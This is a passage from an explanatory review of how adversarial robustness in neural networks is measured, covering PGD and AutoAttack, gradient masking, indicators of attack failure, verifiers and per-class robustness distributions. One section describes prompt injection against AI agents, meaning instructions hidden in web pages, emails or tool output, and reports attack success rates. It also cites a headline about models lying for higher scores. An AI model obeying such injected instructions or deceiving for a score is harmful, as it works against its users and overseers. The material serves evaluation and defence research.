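# Locating and explaining adversarial robustness failures in neural networks

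## What a robustness score counts and what it leaves out

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a neural network keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Ordinary image classifiers have almost none. An attacker can usually make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by shifting every pixel in a carefully chosen direction, by an amount too small for a person to notice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that researchers discovered this more than a decade ago and still haven't settled why it happens.

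Researchers mostly report robustness as one number, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. This number is enough to rank networks, but it is not much help in finding or repairing their failures. That requires other methods: sampling around an input, formal proof, measuring decision boundaries, controlled training experiments, and tracing computations inside the network.

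### Classifiers, budgets and scores

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit.

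An attacker tries to move an image across that boundary with a small change. Researchers define "small" by choosing a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest size allowed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the summed squares of the changes. For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. Text needs a different measure. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) count edits, using the example of a spam filter that lets a message through once the sender deletes one unimportant word.

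An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget so that the network misclassifies it, although the correct answer has not changed. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget, including no change. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial example. If the attacker targets only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, the measured robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

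### When a linear classifier changes its decision

For the simplest kind of classifier no attack is necessary, because a short calculation settles which images are vulnerable. Suppose every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Take the correct class and one rival, and subtract the rival's logit from the correct one. The result, the logit gap, is again a weighted sum:

g(x) = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ + b

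Here vᵢ is the correct class's weight on input i minus the rival's, and b is the same difference between their constants. The correct class scores higher than the rival as long as g(x) is positive.

Now let the attacker add δᵢ to each input, with no δᵢ larger than ε in either direction. The gap changes by the sum of the products vᵢδᵢ. To push it down as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε wherever vᵢ is positive and adds ε wherever vᵢ is negative. Each input then lowers the gap by ε|vᵢ|, and no permitted change does more. So the rival can overtake the correct class exactly when

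g(x) < ε × (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|)

(This ignores one detail: a pixel that is already black cannot get darker, so on real images the achievable shift is a little smaller.)

With 3,072 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. Multiplying by 8/255 gives a shift of about 0.96, which is enough to flip the classification of any image whose gap is smaller than that. Each input contributes only about 0.0003, but thousands of these contributions add up because they all point the same way. Random noise of the same size does far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has absolute value 0.01 and each input moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller. This arithmetic is the basis of local linearity, one of the standard explanations of adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues credit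 this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) and list it alongside several rival accounts.

The same inequality gives the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. Setting the two sides equal and solving for ε shows that the L∞ margin against this rival is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights. An image with a gap of 0.5 has a margin of 0.5/30.72, or about 4.15/255, so it is safe at a budget of 4/255 and vulnerable at 8/255. With several rivals, the margin is the smallest of these distances. Under the L2 norm, the divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so an image's margin depends on the norm and is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated.

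### Search and proof in deep networks

In a deep network, the weights vᵢ depend on the image. Many deep networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal and replace a negative one with zero. While the same units stay on, the network computes a single linear function and the formula holds. Moving the image switches some units on and others off, which changes the weights. Within a budget of 8/255, an image may cross many regions, each with its own linear function. The formula therefore gives only an estimate of the margin when it uses the weights from the starting image, and that estimate can be too high or too low.

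One way to search for the worst case is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at the image or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is, with respect to each input value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result to stay within the budget. It repeats this process, often for dozens of steps, recomputing the gradient each time. On a two-class linear classifier, one full-sized step reaches the worst case derived above. On a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, and repeating the steps lets the attack follow those changes.

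Measured robust accuracy counts the images on which every attack tried so far has failed. Some of those images may still be vulnerable, because an attack can stop in the wrong place or break down for a technical reason, and nobody can try every point within the perturbation budget. A successful attack does prove that an image is vulnerable, because it produces an adversarial example that can be checked. Trying a better attack can therefore only lower the count, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

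Evaluators combine attacks to keep the estimate tight. They usually use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of white-box attacks, which use the network's internals, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. *RobustBench* (Croce et al., 2021) cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all of the robustness evaluations in the original publications. It also invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks designed for a particular defence, because new defences can overfit to a fixed test.

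A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within the budget changes the decision. Zhang and Sun distinguish complete verifiers, which certify every robust image, from incomplete ones, which never certify a vulnerable image but may fail to certify a robust one. The share of images that a verifier certifies is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

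### Current scores

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of the 2021 paper, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy found in any known evaluation. In its table of April 2, 2026, the top classifier correctly classifies 93.68% of test images when they are unmodified and 73.71% under attack at ε = 8/255. Attacks therefore succeed on about 21% of the images it otherwise gets right. A network with standard training scores 94.78% on unmodified images and 0.0% under attack.

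Adversarial training accounts for much of the gap between those two networks. It trains a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that the network learns to keep its prediction under perturbations within the budget. The leaderboard's entry from the 2018 paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* scores 44.04%. The leading entry as of April 2026 comes from a 2024 paper and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

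A robustness score is an upper estimate because a stronger attack can lower it, as happened to MeanSparse, which is second on the CIFAR-10 table. MeanSparse modified the leading network and reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A gradient attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

A small network near the bottom of the table was built for verification. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Only about 40 of the 10,000 test images are left undecided, so its true robust accuracy is practically known. The trade-off is a low ordinary accuracy of 44.73%. Zhang and Sun describe this as normal for certified training, which builds a verifier's bounds into the training objective. They report that its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training.

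They also doubt that any method could reach 100% certified robust accuracy. Some images have no certain label even before an attack (their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog), and requiring the same decision throughout the neighbourhood of each image spreads that uncertainty to more images. By their analysis, this limits certified robust accuracy whatever the training method, and the limit falls as ε grows.

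Developers of language models tend to publish attack success rates instead. The main threat they test is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and an AI agent that processes the text follows them. These tests usually have no ε because the attacker may write anything, and the closest equivalent is a limit on the number of attempts. Anthropic included such tests in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the developer's own report on the model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card lists an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The browser result calls for some caution, because if the 129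 scenarios were a random sample of what an attacker might do, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

Other models do much worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a later Gray Swan comparison in which results ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Two models with the same score

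Two hypothetical image classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same 100 images, ten from each of ten classes, and both score 50% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Model A fails on every image in five classes and none in the other five, and each failing image has a margin just under 8/255. Model B fails on five images in every class, all with margins under 1/255.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
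| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | 50% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 | 100% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy of the worst class at ε = 8/255 | 0% | 50% |

Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin larger than ε. It is one point on a curve, averaged over all classes. Models A and B both score 50% at the full budget, but at half that budget A classifies every image correctly and B has not improved at all. Changing each colour value by one brightness level is enough to make B fail on the images it gets wrong. However, at the full budget A fails completely on five classes, while B does not fail completely on any. Which model is preferable depends on what the attacker can do and which classes matter, and the 50% score does not measure either.

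The example separates where in input space the failures lie from the conditions under which they occur. The score doesn't show either of these, or which parts of the network produce the failures.

Locating failures means finding which images and classes fail, as in model A, and how common failures are in the neighbourhood of each image. An attack stops at one adversarial example, which might be a rare point in a region of correct decisions or one of a great many (the misclassified share of a region is its violation rate). Counting successful attacks does not help if they are all alike. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small language model, one finding 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers then retrained the model separately on each tool's successes.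 At worst, new attacks succeeded against the model retrained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other in 11 of 40. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools rewording a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, though the pattern held in three of the four set-ups they ran.

Published rates sometimes show signs of the same unevenness. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within fifteen. If the attempts were independent, with a 3.1% chance each, at least one of the fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower reported rate suggests that attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, but the two percentages are not enough to identify which.

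A robustness score depends on the test conditions, including the budget, the norm, the strength of the attack and, for language models, the setting and any safeguards around the model. Changing these conditions can move the score across nearly the whole scale. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Quoting any one of these figures as the model's robustness would be misleading.

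In a linear classifier, the parts responsible for a failure are again easy to identify, because the formula gives each input a contribution of ε|vᵢ| and these contributions can be ranked. A deep network passes the change through many layers. Two networks could have identical margins on every test image, and therefore the same robustness score at every ε, even if the change takes effect through a few late units in one and builds up gradually across all layers in the other. To tell them apart, a researcher has to alter the internal activations and check whether the original decision returns.

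## Checking whether the attack itself failed

A robustness score counts an image as robust when an attack finds no adversarial example for it, even if one exists and the attack searched badly. Such misses matter more for a map of failures than for an average, because each one marks a vulnerable spot on the map as safe.

### How a network can look robust without being robust

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a network whose gradient is useless will look robust to it. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's machine learning conference ICLR, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, using perturbations no larger than the original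 papers allowed.

Some of these defences included a step with no usable derivative. Others randomised the input or the network, so the gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. A few passed the input through a network many times, which made the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation.

Overconfidence can have the same effect in a network with no special defence. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes with a logit gap of g equals log(1 + e^−g). The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + e^g), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and about two billionths at a gap of 20. At gaps a little above 100, the slope is too small for a 32-bit number and becomes zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it still works with tiny gradients, but a gradient of zero gives it no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100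 would leave every decision and margin unchanged, but it would turn a gap of 5 into 500 and stop the attack from making progress. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in classifiers trained on voting data. Their confidence was often at the maximum and their gradients came out as zero, but the attack worked again with a modified loss.

Even adversarial training can cause gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, sometimes produces networks with a jagged loss surface, and that ten-step PGD overestimates the robust accuracy of these networks.

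An attack can also fail when the gradients are fine, because it takes too few steps, starts at a point from which every uphill path ends on a plateau, or contains a bug.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021; presented at NeurIPS 2022) describes six automatic tests for these breakdowns.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
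|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the image is zero, or computing it returns an error | Substitute a usable derivative for the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Keep the best point found |
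| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in network that the attack used, but not the real one | Attack all parts of the real defence together |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

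The first repair can be used, for example, against a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The attacker runs the compression as normal, but computes the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image is close to the original. Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The last indicator works because an attacker with no limit on how much the image can change could replace it with one from another class. An input with a different decision must therefore exist, and if the attack can't reach one, the search is at fault.

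An evaluator runs the first two tests on ten images before the attack, because a failure there makes the rest pointless. After the attack, the evaluator runs the next three tests, fixes any problems they reveal, and reruns the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no test has flagged a problem, the evaluator tries the unlimited attack on ten images.

Pintor and colleagues applied this to more than 15 models. For seven published defences, they reproduced the original evaluation on 100 test images and then repaired the attack.

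| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack | Indicators triggered by the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
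| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

The percentages are robust accuracies. For ensemble diversity, the only change to the attack was running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10. Two control networks triggered no indicators. The one with standard training scored 0%, and the one with adversarial training scored 48%. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the seven defences because earlier work had already exposed errors in their evaluations, so the results show that the indicators would have caught those errors, but not how common bad evaluations are.

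In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the attack's loss. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left defensive distillation at 99% with the cross-entropy loss and at 0% with a loss based on ratios between logits. It left the "Weakness into a Strength" detector at 3% with cross-entropy and at 68% with the ratio loss. Running both and keeping the lower result would have corrected these two evaluations, but would still have left the JPEG defence at about 51%.

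Six more image classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, each triggered the last indicator on between two and ten of the ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. That is a fair warning, but the indicator doesn't measure how large the error in each evaluation is.

### Nineteen robust networks and their wrong answers

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on the size of the error in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks, all trained for robustness, at ε = 8/255. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success.

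The networks mostly confused a few pairs of classes. They mistook cats for dogs and cars for trucks, and vice versa. They also confused planes with ships, and deer with frogs or birds, perhaps because their backgrounds look alike. The 17 most robust networks all classified the same 3,319 of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly and the same 2,471 incorrectly.

Some of this pattern came from the attack. On one network, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss never succeeded against cars or trucks, so a class-by-class map based on that attack would have shown them as safe. Schwinn and colleagues then built Jitter, a loss that adds random noise to the network's outputs so that the search tries more directions. Jitter reached a much wider range of wrong classes and lowered the network's accuracy by more than three points.

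Confidence also distorted estimates of robust accuracy. Ordinary PGD overestimated it by more than seven points, compared with stronger attacks, on all four networks with unusual outputs or gradients. Two were overconfident, averaging 0.948 confidence compared with 0.666 for most of the other networks. The other two had logits so close to zero that no class ever received a probability above 0.51, and their loss barely changed from one step to the next.

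The clearest evidence that the scale of the outputs weakened the attack comes from one of these underconfident networks. It scored 52.3% under the cross-entropy attack. Rescaling the logits inside the attack's loss, with no change to the network, reduced this to 18.3%. The full Jitter loss lowered it to 7.5%, and doubling the steps and adding random restarts lowered it to 1.0%.

For the 15 networks with ordinary outputs, Jitter beat the best earlier loss by only 0.1 to 1.3 points. Schwinn and colleagues tuned the noise level separately for each network, which helped Jitter a little. Their benchmark also included networks from four of the papers behind the six flagged classifiers. Jitter lowered the estimate by 0.2 to 0.7 points on the networks from three of these papers, and by 2.3 points on the network from the fourth, or 6.5 points with the larger number of steps and restarts.

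### What evaluators do now

AutoAttack, released in 2020, is now the standard way to handle much of this. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two versions of Auto-PGD, a search for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. One of the Auto-PGD versions targets several wrong classes in turn and uses the ratio loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. AutoAttack also prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench flags an entry if Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, which is a classic symptom of gradient masking.

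Researchers still take shortcuts, some of them harmless. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs AutoAttack for 40 steps instead of 100 and leaves out one of its parts. It reports that its accuracies are about 0.5% too high as a result.

Software is a bigger risk. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations under a cap on the number of queries to the network. It scored each one by how close it came, across all perturbation budgets, to the best result any of them achieved. In one CIFAR-10 test, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in a popular library, where a default of five restarts instead of one used up the queries. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, two versions of the attack scored 97% and 39.1%, and the visible difference was the default loss. A researcher using the lower-scoring versions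 would have overestimated the network's robustness.

The unlimited attack has also become a common sanity check. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a milder form of it on defences that compress the image. With 400 steps of PGD and a large ε, every model failed except one, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to masking.

Passing such checks proves less than many papers have assumed. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of masking:

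- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- attacks without access to the network's internals do better than attacks with it
- unlimited attacks fall short of 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate

The checklist of five signs of gradient obfuscation was published with a warning that it might be incomplete, but later papers treated a clean result as proof that a defence was real. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. At ε = 4/255 on 100 ImageNet classes, the noise appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.94% to 60.38%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 42.62%,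 about eight points lower than without the noise.

*Fluently Lying* (2026) still uses the weak inference. It argues that masking does not explain its results on an object detector, partly because attacks transferred from other networks are less effective than direct ones, and it leaves the full AutoAttack for future work. The transfer comparison is reasonable evidence, but the noisy network in the counterexample would have passed the same test.

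### Recording the whole attack

An attack's path might hold more information than its end point. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained a network with two convolutional layers in three ways and measured robust accuracy using 20-step PGD with three random restarts.

| Training | Unmodified images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
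|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one full PGD run for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were close, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Gradient alignment, the similarity between the gradients at successive steps, was lower at the first step in the more robust network (0.198 against 0.758), so a steady gradient did not indicate robustness. Durgule concludes that steps-to-failure, the step at which the decision first changes, separates the networks best. The standard network failed almost immediately, the network trained at ε = 0.1 failed at scattered steps, and the network trained at ε = 0.2 kept its decision on many images throughout the attack.

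The comparison mixes two attack budgets. The published curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks are only 2.3 points apart, but the 60-point gap that Durgule sets against the similar loss curves appears at ε = 0.2. Similar loss curves are unsurprising for two networks with similar robustness at the same budget. The accuracies also imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survive at ε = 0.1, so the two networks' failure times can differ only among the small remainder. Steps-to-failure also has a built-in advantage, because the share of images that never fail is the run's robust accuracy among the images tested.

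The study has one author, tests one small network design and records one run per image, and a different random start could change when an image fails. It does support the modest claim that a smooth, settled loss curve shows the optimiser is working but is weak evidence of how robust the network is.

### Checks for a map of failures

An error of half a percentage point rarely matters in a ranking, but it can matter in a map. On CIFAR-10 it amounts to 50 test images, and if all 50 are trucks, the map is wrong for one truck in twenty. Testing ten images for gradient masking is enough to reject a bad evaluation, but every image that the map marks as safe needs to be checked. The gradient at the image should be non-zero and stable, the loss should have levelled off, and the attack should have returned the best point it found. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed from the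 same image. Within the budget, attacks aimed at each of the other classes should fail, and so should an attack that uses no gradients. For a randomised network, all of these checks must average over the randomness. An image that does not pass every check should be labelled "unresolved".

None of these checks can prove that an image has no adversarial example; that requires a verifier. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which catch known bugs but can't certify that a program is bug-free. Their repaired attack on k-winners-take-all left robust accuracy at 9% and still triggered two indicators, so the true figure may be lower.

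## Comparing failures across inputs, classes and trained models

Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images whose margin is larger than ε. If researchers also record the size of each margin, they can see how close a typical image is to failing and how many images have much smaller margins than usual. They can then check whether those images come from the same few classes and whether other networks fail on them too.

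### The median and the lower tail

The simplest summary of a set of margins is the median, the margin of the middle image when the images are sorted by margin. Two networks with the same median can differ greatly in the lower tail, for example the tenth of images with the smallest margins. The lower tail matters more for security, because an attacker who can choose the image will choose one with a small margin.

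In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) compared 20 pathology encoders, networks that convert small tiles of a microscope slide into lists of numbers. They scored each tile between −1 and 1. The score is positive if the tile's numbers are closer to those of the same tissue type from other hospitals than to those of a different type from the same hospital. Two encoders, Virchow2 and CONCH, both have a median of 0.20, but 12.9% of Virchow2's scores and 22.5% of CONCH's are zero or negative. The lowest tenth of scores averages −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH. The scores measure sensitivity to confounders, such as a hospital's staining and scanning methods, and not to attacks, so the example shows only that encoders with the same median can differ in their lowest scores.

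A robustness curve is the usual way to plot adversarial margins. It shows the share of images with a margin above ε for each value of ε. The curve starts at the network's accuracy on unperturbed images and falls as ε grows, passing 50% at the median margin.

### Finding each image's margin with a verifier

An attack can only overestimate a margin, because it may miss a closer adversarial example. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier instead. It defines an image's critical ε as the largest ε at which the network provably still classifies the image correctly, and calls the set of these values over many images a robustness distribution.

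Their main experiment covers 12 small networks with standard training that classify greyscale handwritten digits from MNIST. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped any that the network already misclassified. They then searched for each remaining image's critical ε among 200 values, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A proof that an image is safe at one value also holds at all smaller values, and an adversarial example at one value also counts at all larger ones, so each result narrows the search. The search runs two queries at once and cancels one if the other's result makes it redundant. If the verifier proves an image safe at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the recorded critical ε is 0.003.

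The search took about 12 queries and nearly two hours per image on average, with a limit of one hour per query. In 61 of 2,301 cases, the verifier ran out of time or memory on a value between the last proof and the first adversarial example. The search then kept the lower, proven value, which left a wider gap.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the margins were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images have fairly small margins and a few have much larger ones. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this pattern could let researchers estimate a network's robustness without verifying many images.

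The evidence for the log-normal shape is weakest in the lower tail. The shape was tested with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical difference between two cumulative curves. With 100 images, the test rejects the log-normal shape at the usual 5% level only if that difference reaches about 13 percentage points. If the fitted curve put 2% of images below some small ε and the true share were 10%, the network could still pass the test.

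The same test found no difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured three of these networks on a larger sample, up to 1,000 training and 1,000 test images each, and did find a significant difference for one of them, called "net".

Adversarial training raised the critical ε of fully connected networks across the whole distribution, including for images that were already fairly robust. Most of these networks no longer had log-normal distributions after the training, and they were much harder to verify. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks, the verifier failed on every query for 62% of the test images. For a small convolutional MNIST network trained similarly, 98% of the images had at least one unresolved query between the proven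 value and the first adversarial example. Verified distributions are therefore practical only for small networks at present, and adversarial training can make even those distributions imprecise.

### Robustness curves that cross

The ranking of two networks can reverse as ε grows. For example, "net" is ahead of "relu_4_1024" at ε = 0.012 but well behind it at ε = 0.04.

| Network and sample | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.04 |
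|---|---|---|
| net, first 100 training images | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024, first 100 training images | 93% | 66% |
| net, about 1,000 images | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| relu_4_1024, about 1,000 images | 93.9% | 71.9% |

The first two rows come from the 12-network study and the last two from the per-class study. All four cover only images that the network classifies correctly before any change. Including the misclassified images would widen net's lead at the smaller ε, because net misclassifies 25 of 1,000 unmodified test images and relu_4_1024 misclassifies 65.

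The curves cross because relu_4_1024 has the highest median margin of the 12 networks but also some images with very small margins. A researcher who tested only at ε = 0.012, a common choice in verification research, would prefer net. For some other pairs, the curves do not cross. On the training images, relu_4_1024 was ahead of the network with the lowest median margin at every ε, so testing at any ε would have ranked those two correctly.

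The two samples also differ in net's lower tail. None of the first 100 images failed at 0.012, but about one in twenty did in the larger sample. If the 100 images had been drawn at random from that larger group, the chance that none would fail was about one in 200. They were probably easier than average, which is a good reason to choose test images at random.

### Whether the same images are weak everywhere

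Bosman and colleagues tested whether networks share weak images by ranking the images by critical ε for each network and comparing every pair of rankings. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The correlation was highest, at 0.82, for two networks of similar design on training images. For net and relu_4_1024 it was only 0.13 on test images, so one network's weak images would poorly predict the other's.

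Images can also be weak under natural changes, without any attack. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) studied nine combinations of three network designs and three image datasets. They made "neighbours" of each image by rotating it up to 30 degrees and shifting it up to three pixels in each direction. An image's neighbour accuracy is the share of these versions, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. They called an image weak if its neighbour accuracy fell below a threshold such as 0.75. Because neighbour accuracy is an average over random natural changes, it can be high even for an image that a deliberate attack would easily cause the network to misclassify.

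The weaker an image was, the more the network's predictions varied across its neighbours. Zhong and colleagues measured this variation with the Simpson index, the sum of the squared shares of each predicted class, where a lower index means more variety. If a network assigns two of five neighbours to class A and three to class B, the index is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A split of two, two and one across three classes gives 0.36. Weak images also tended to lie near decision boundaries in the network's internal representation.

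They built two detectors from these findings. The white-box detector uses the activations of the network's second-to-last layer to predict whether an image is weak. It reached an F1 score of up to 91.4%. (F1 combines the share of flagged images that are weak with the share of weak images that it flags.) On self-driving models tested with artificial rain and fog, the best score was 78.9%.

The black-box detector scored higher, up to 99.1%, using only the network's predictions. It generates some neighbours of an image, computes the Simpson index of their predicted classes and flags the image if the index is low. The high score is less impressive because the index overlaps heavily with the definition of a weak image. If at least 75% of the neighbours fall in the correct class, the index can't be lower than 0.75², or about 0.56. The detector is effectively estimating neighbour accuracy without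 knowing the correct label. It could miss a weak image whose neighbours nearly all fall in the same wrong class, since that also produces a high index.

### Differences between classes

Robustness also differs between classes in real networks, though rarely as neatly as in model A from the opening example. In the per-class study, Bosman and colleagues computed a robustness distribution for each digit from 100 training images and another from 100 test images. For relu_4_1024, 36 of the 45 pairs of digits had significantly different distributions, on both training and test images. Chance alone would produce about two such differences.

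The weak digits also varied between networks. One network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit, so the network with the best overall curve may be less robust than another on the class that matters most. Bosman and colleagues give the example of traffic signs, where mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit for a stop sign is far more serious than mistaking it for a 120 km/h limit.

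Robust recall has been proposed as the class-level equivalent of robust accuracy. It is the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly under every change within ε, so it cannot exceed the share classified correctly without any change. On unmodified test images, relu_4_1024 correctly classifies 99.7% of ones but only 82.9% of eights, which limits its robust recall for eights to at most 82.9% at any ε.

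All three networks in this study had standard training. Schwinn and colleagues also found uneven errors in networks trained for robustness, but the attack caused part of that pattern. Class comparisons based on a verifier avoid this problem if the verifier finishes on most images in every class.

### Predicting which networks a longer attack will break

Current complete verifiers cannot handle large networks, so researchers have to compare these networks using attacks, and a short attack can rank them incorrectly. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the records of a short attack can indicate that its ranking may be wrong. They studied 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, using 994 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The "budget" in the title is the number of PGD steps. The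 perturbation budget ε stays fixed, so the results concern more thorough searches within the same limit on perturbation size.

For each correctly classified image, they record the logit gap between the correct class and its closest rival. They also compute the largest drop in that gap that a linear approximation predicts within ε, which is the calculation used earlier for linear classifiers. Dividing everything by this predicted drop gives three quantities:

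- **Slack** is the logit gap before the attack.
- **Shortfall** is the amount by which the actual drop after one full step falls short of the prediction.
- **Drift** is the extra drop that PGD achieves beyond that single step.

The gap that remains after the attack, in the same units, is

remaining gap = slack + shortfall − 1 − drift

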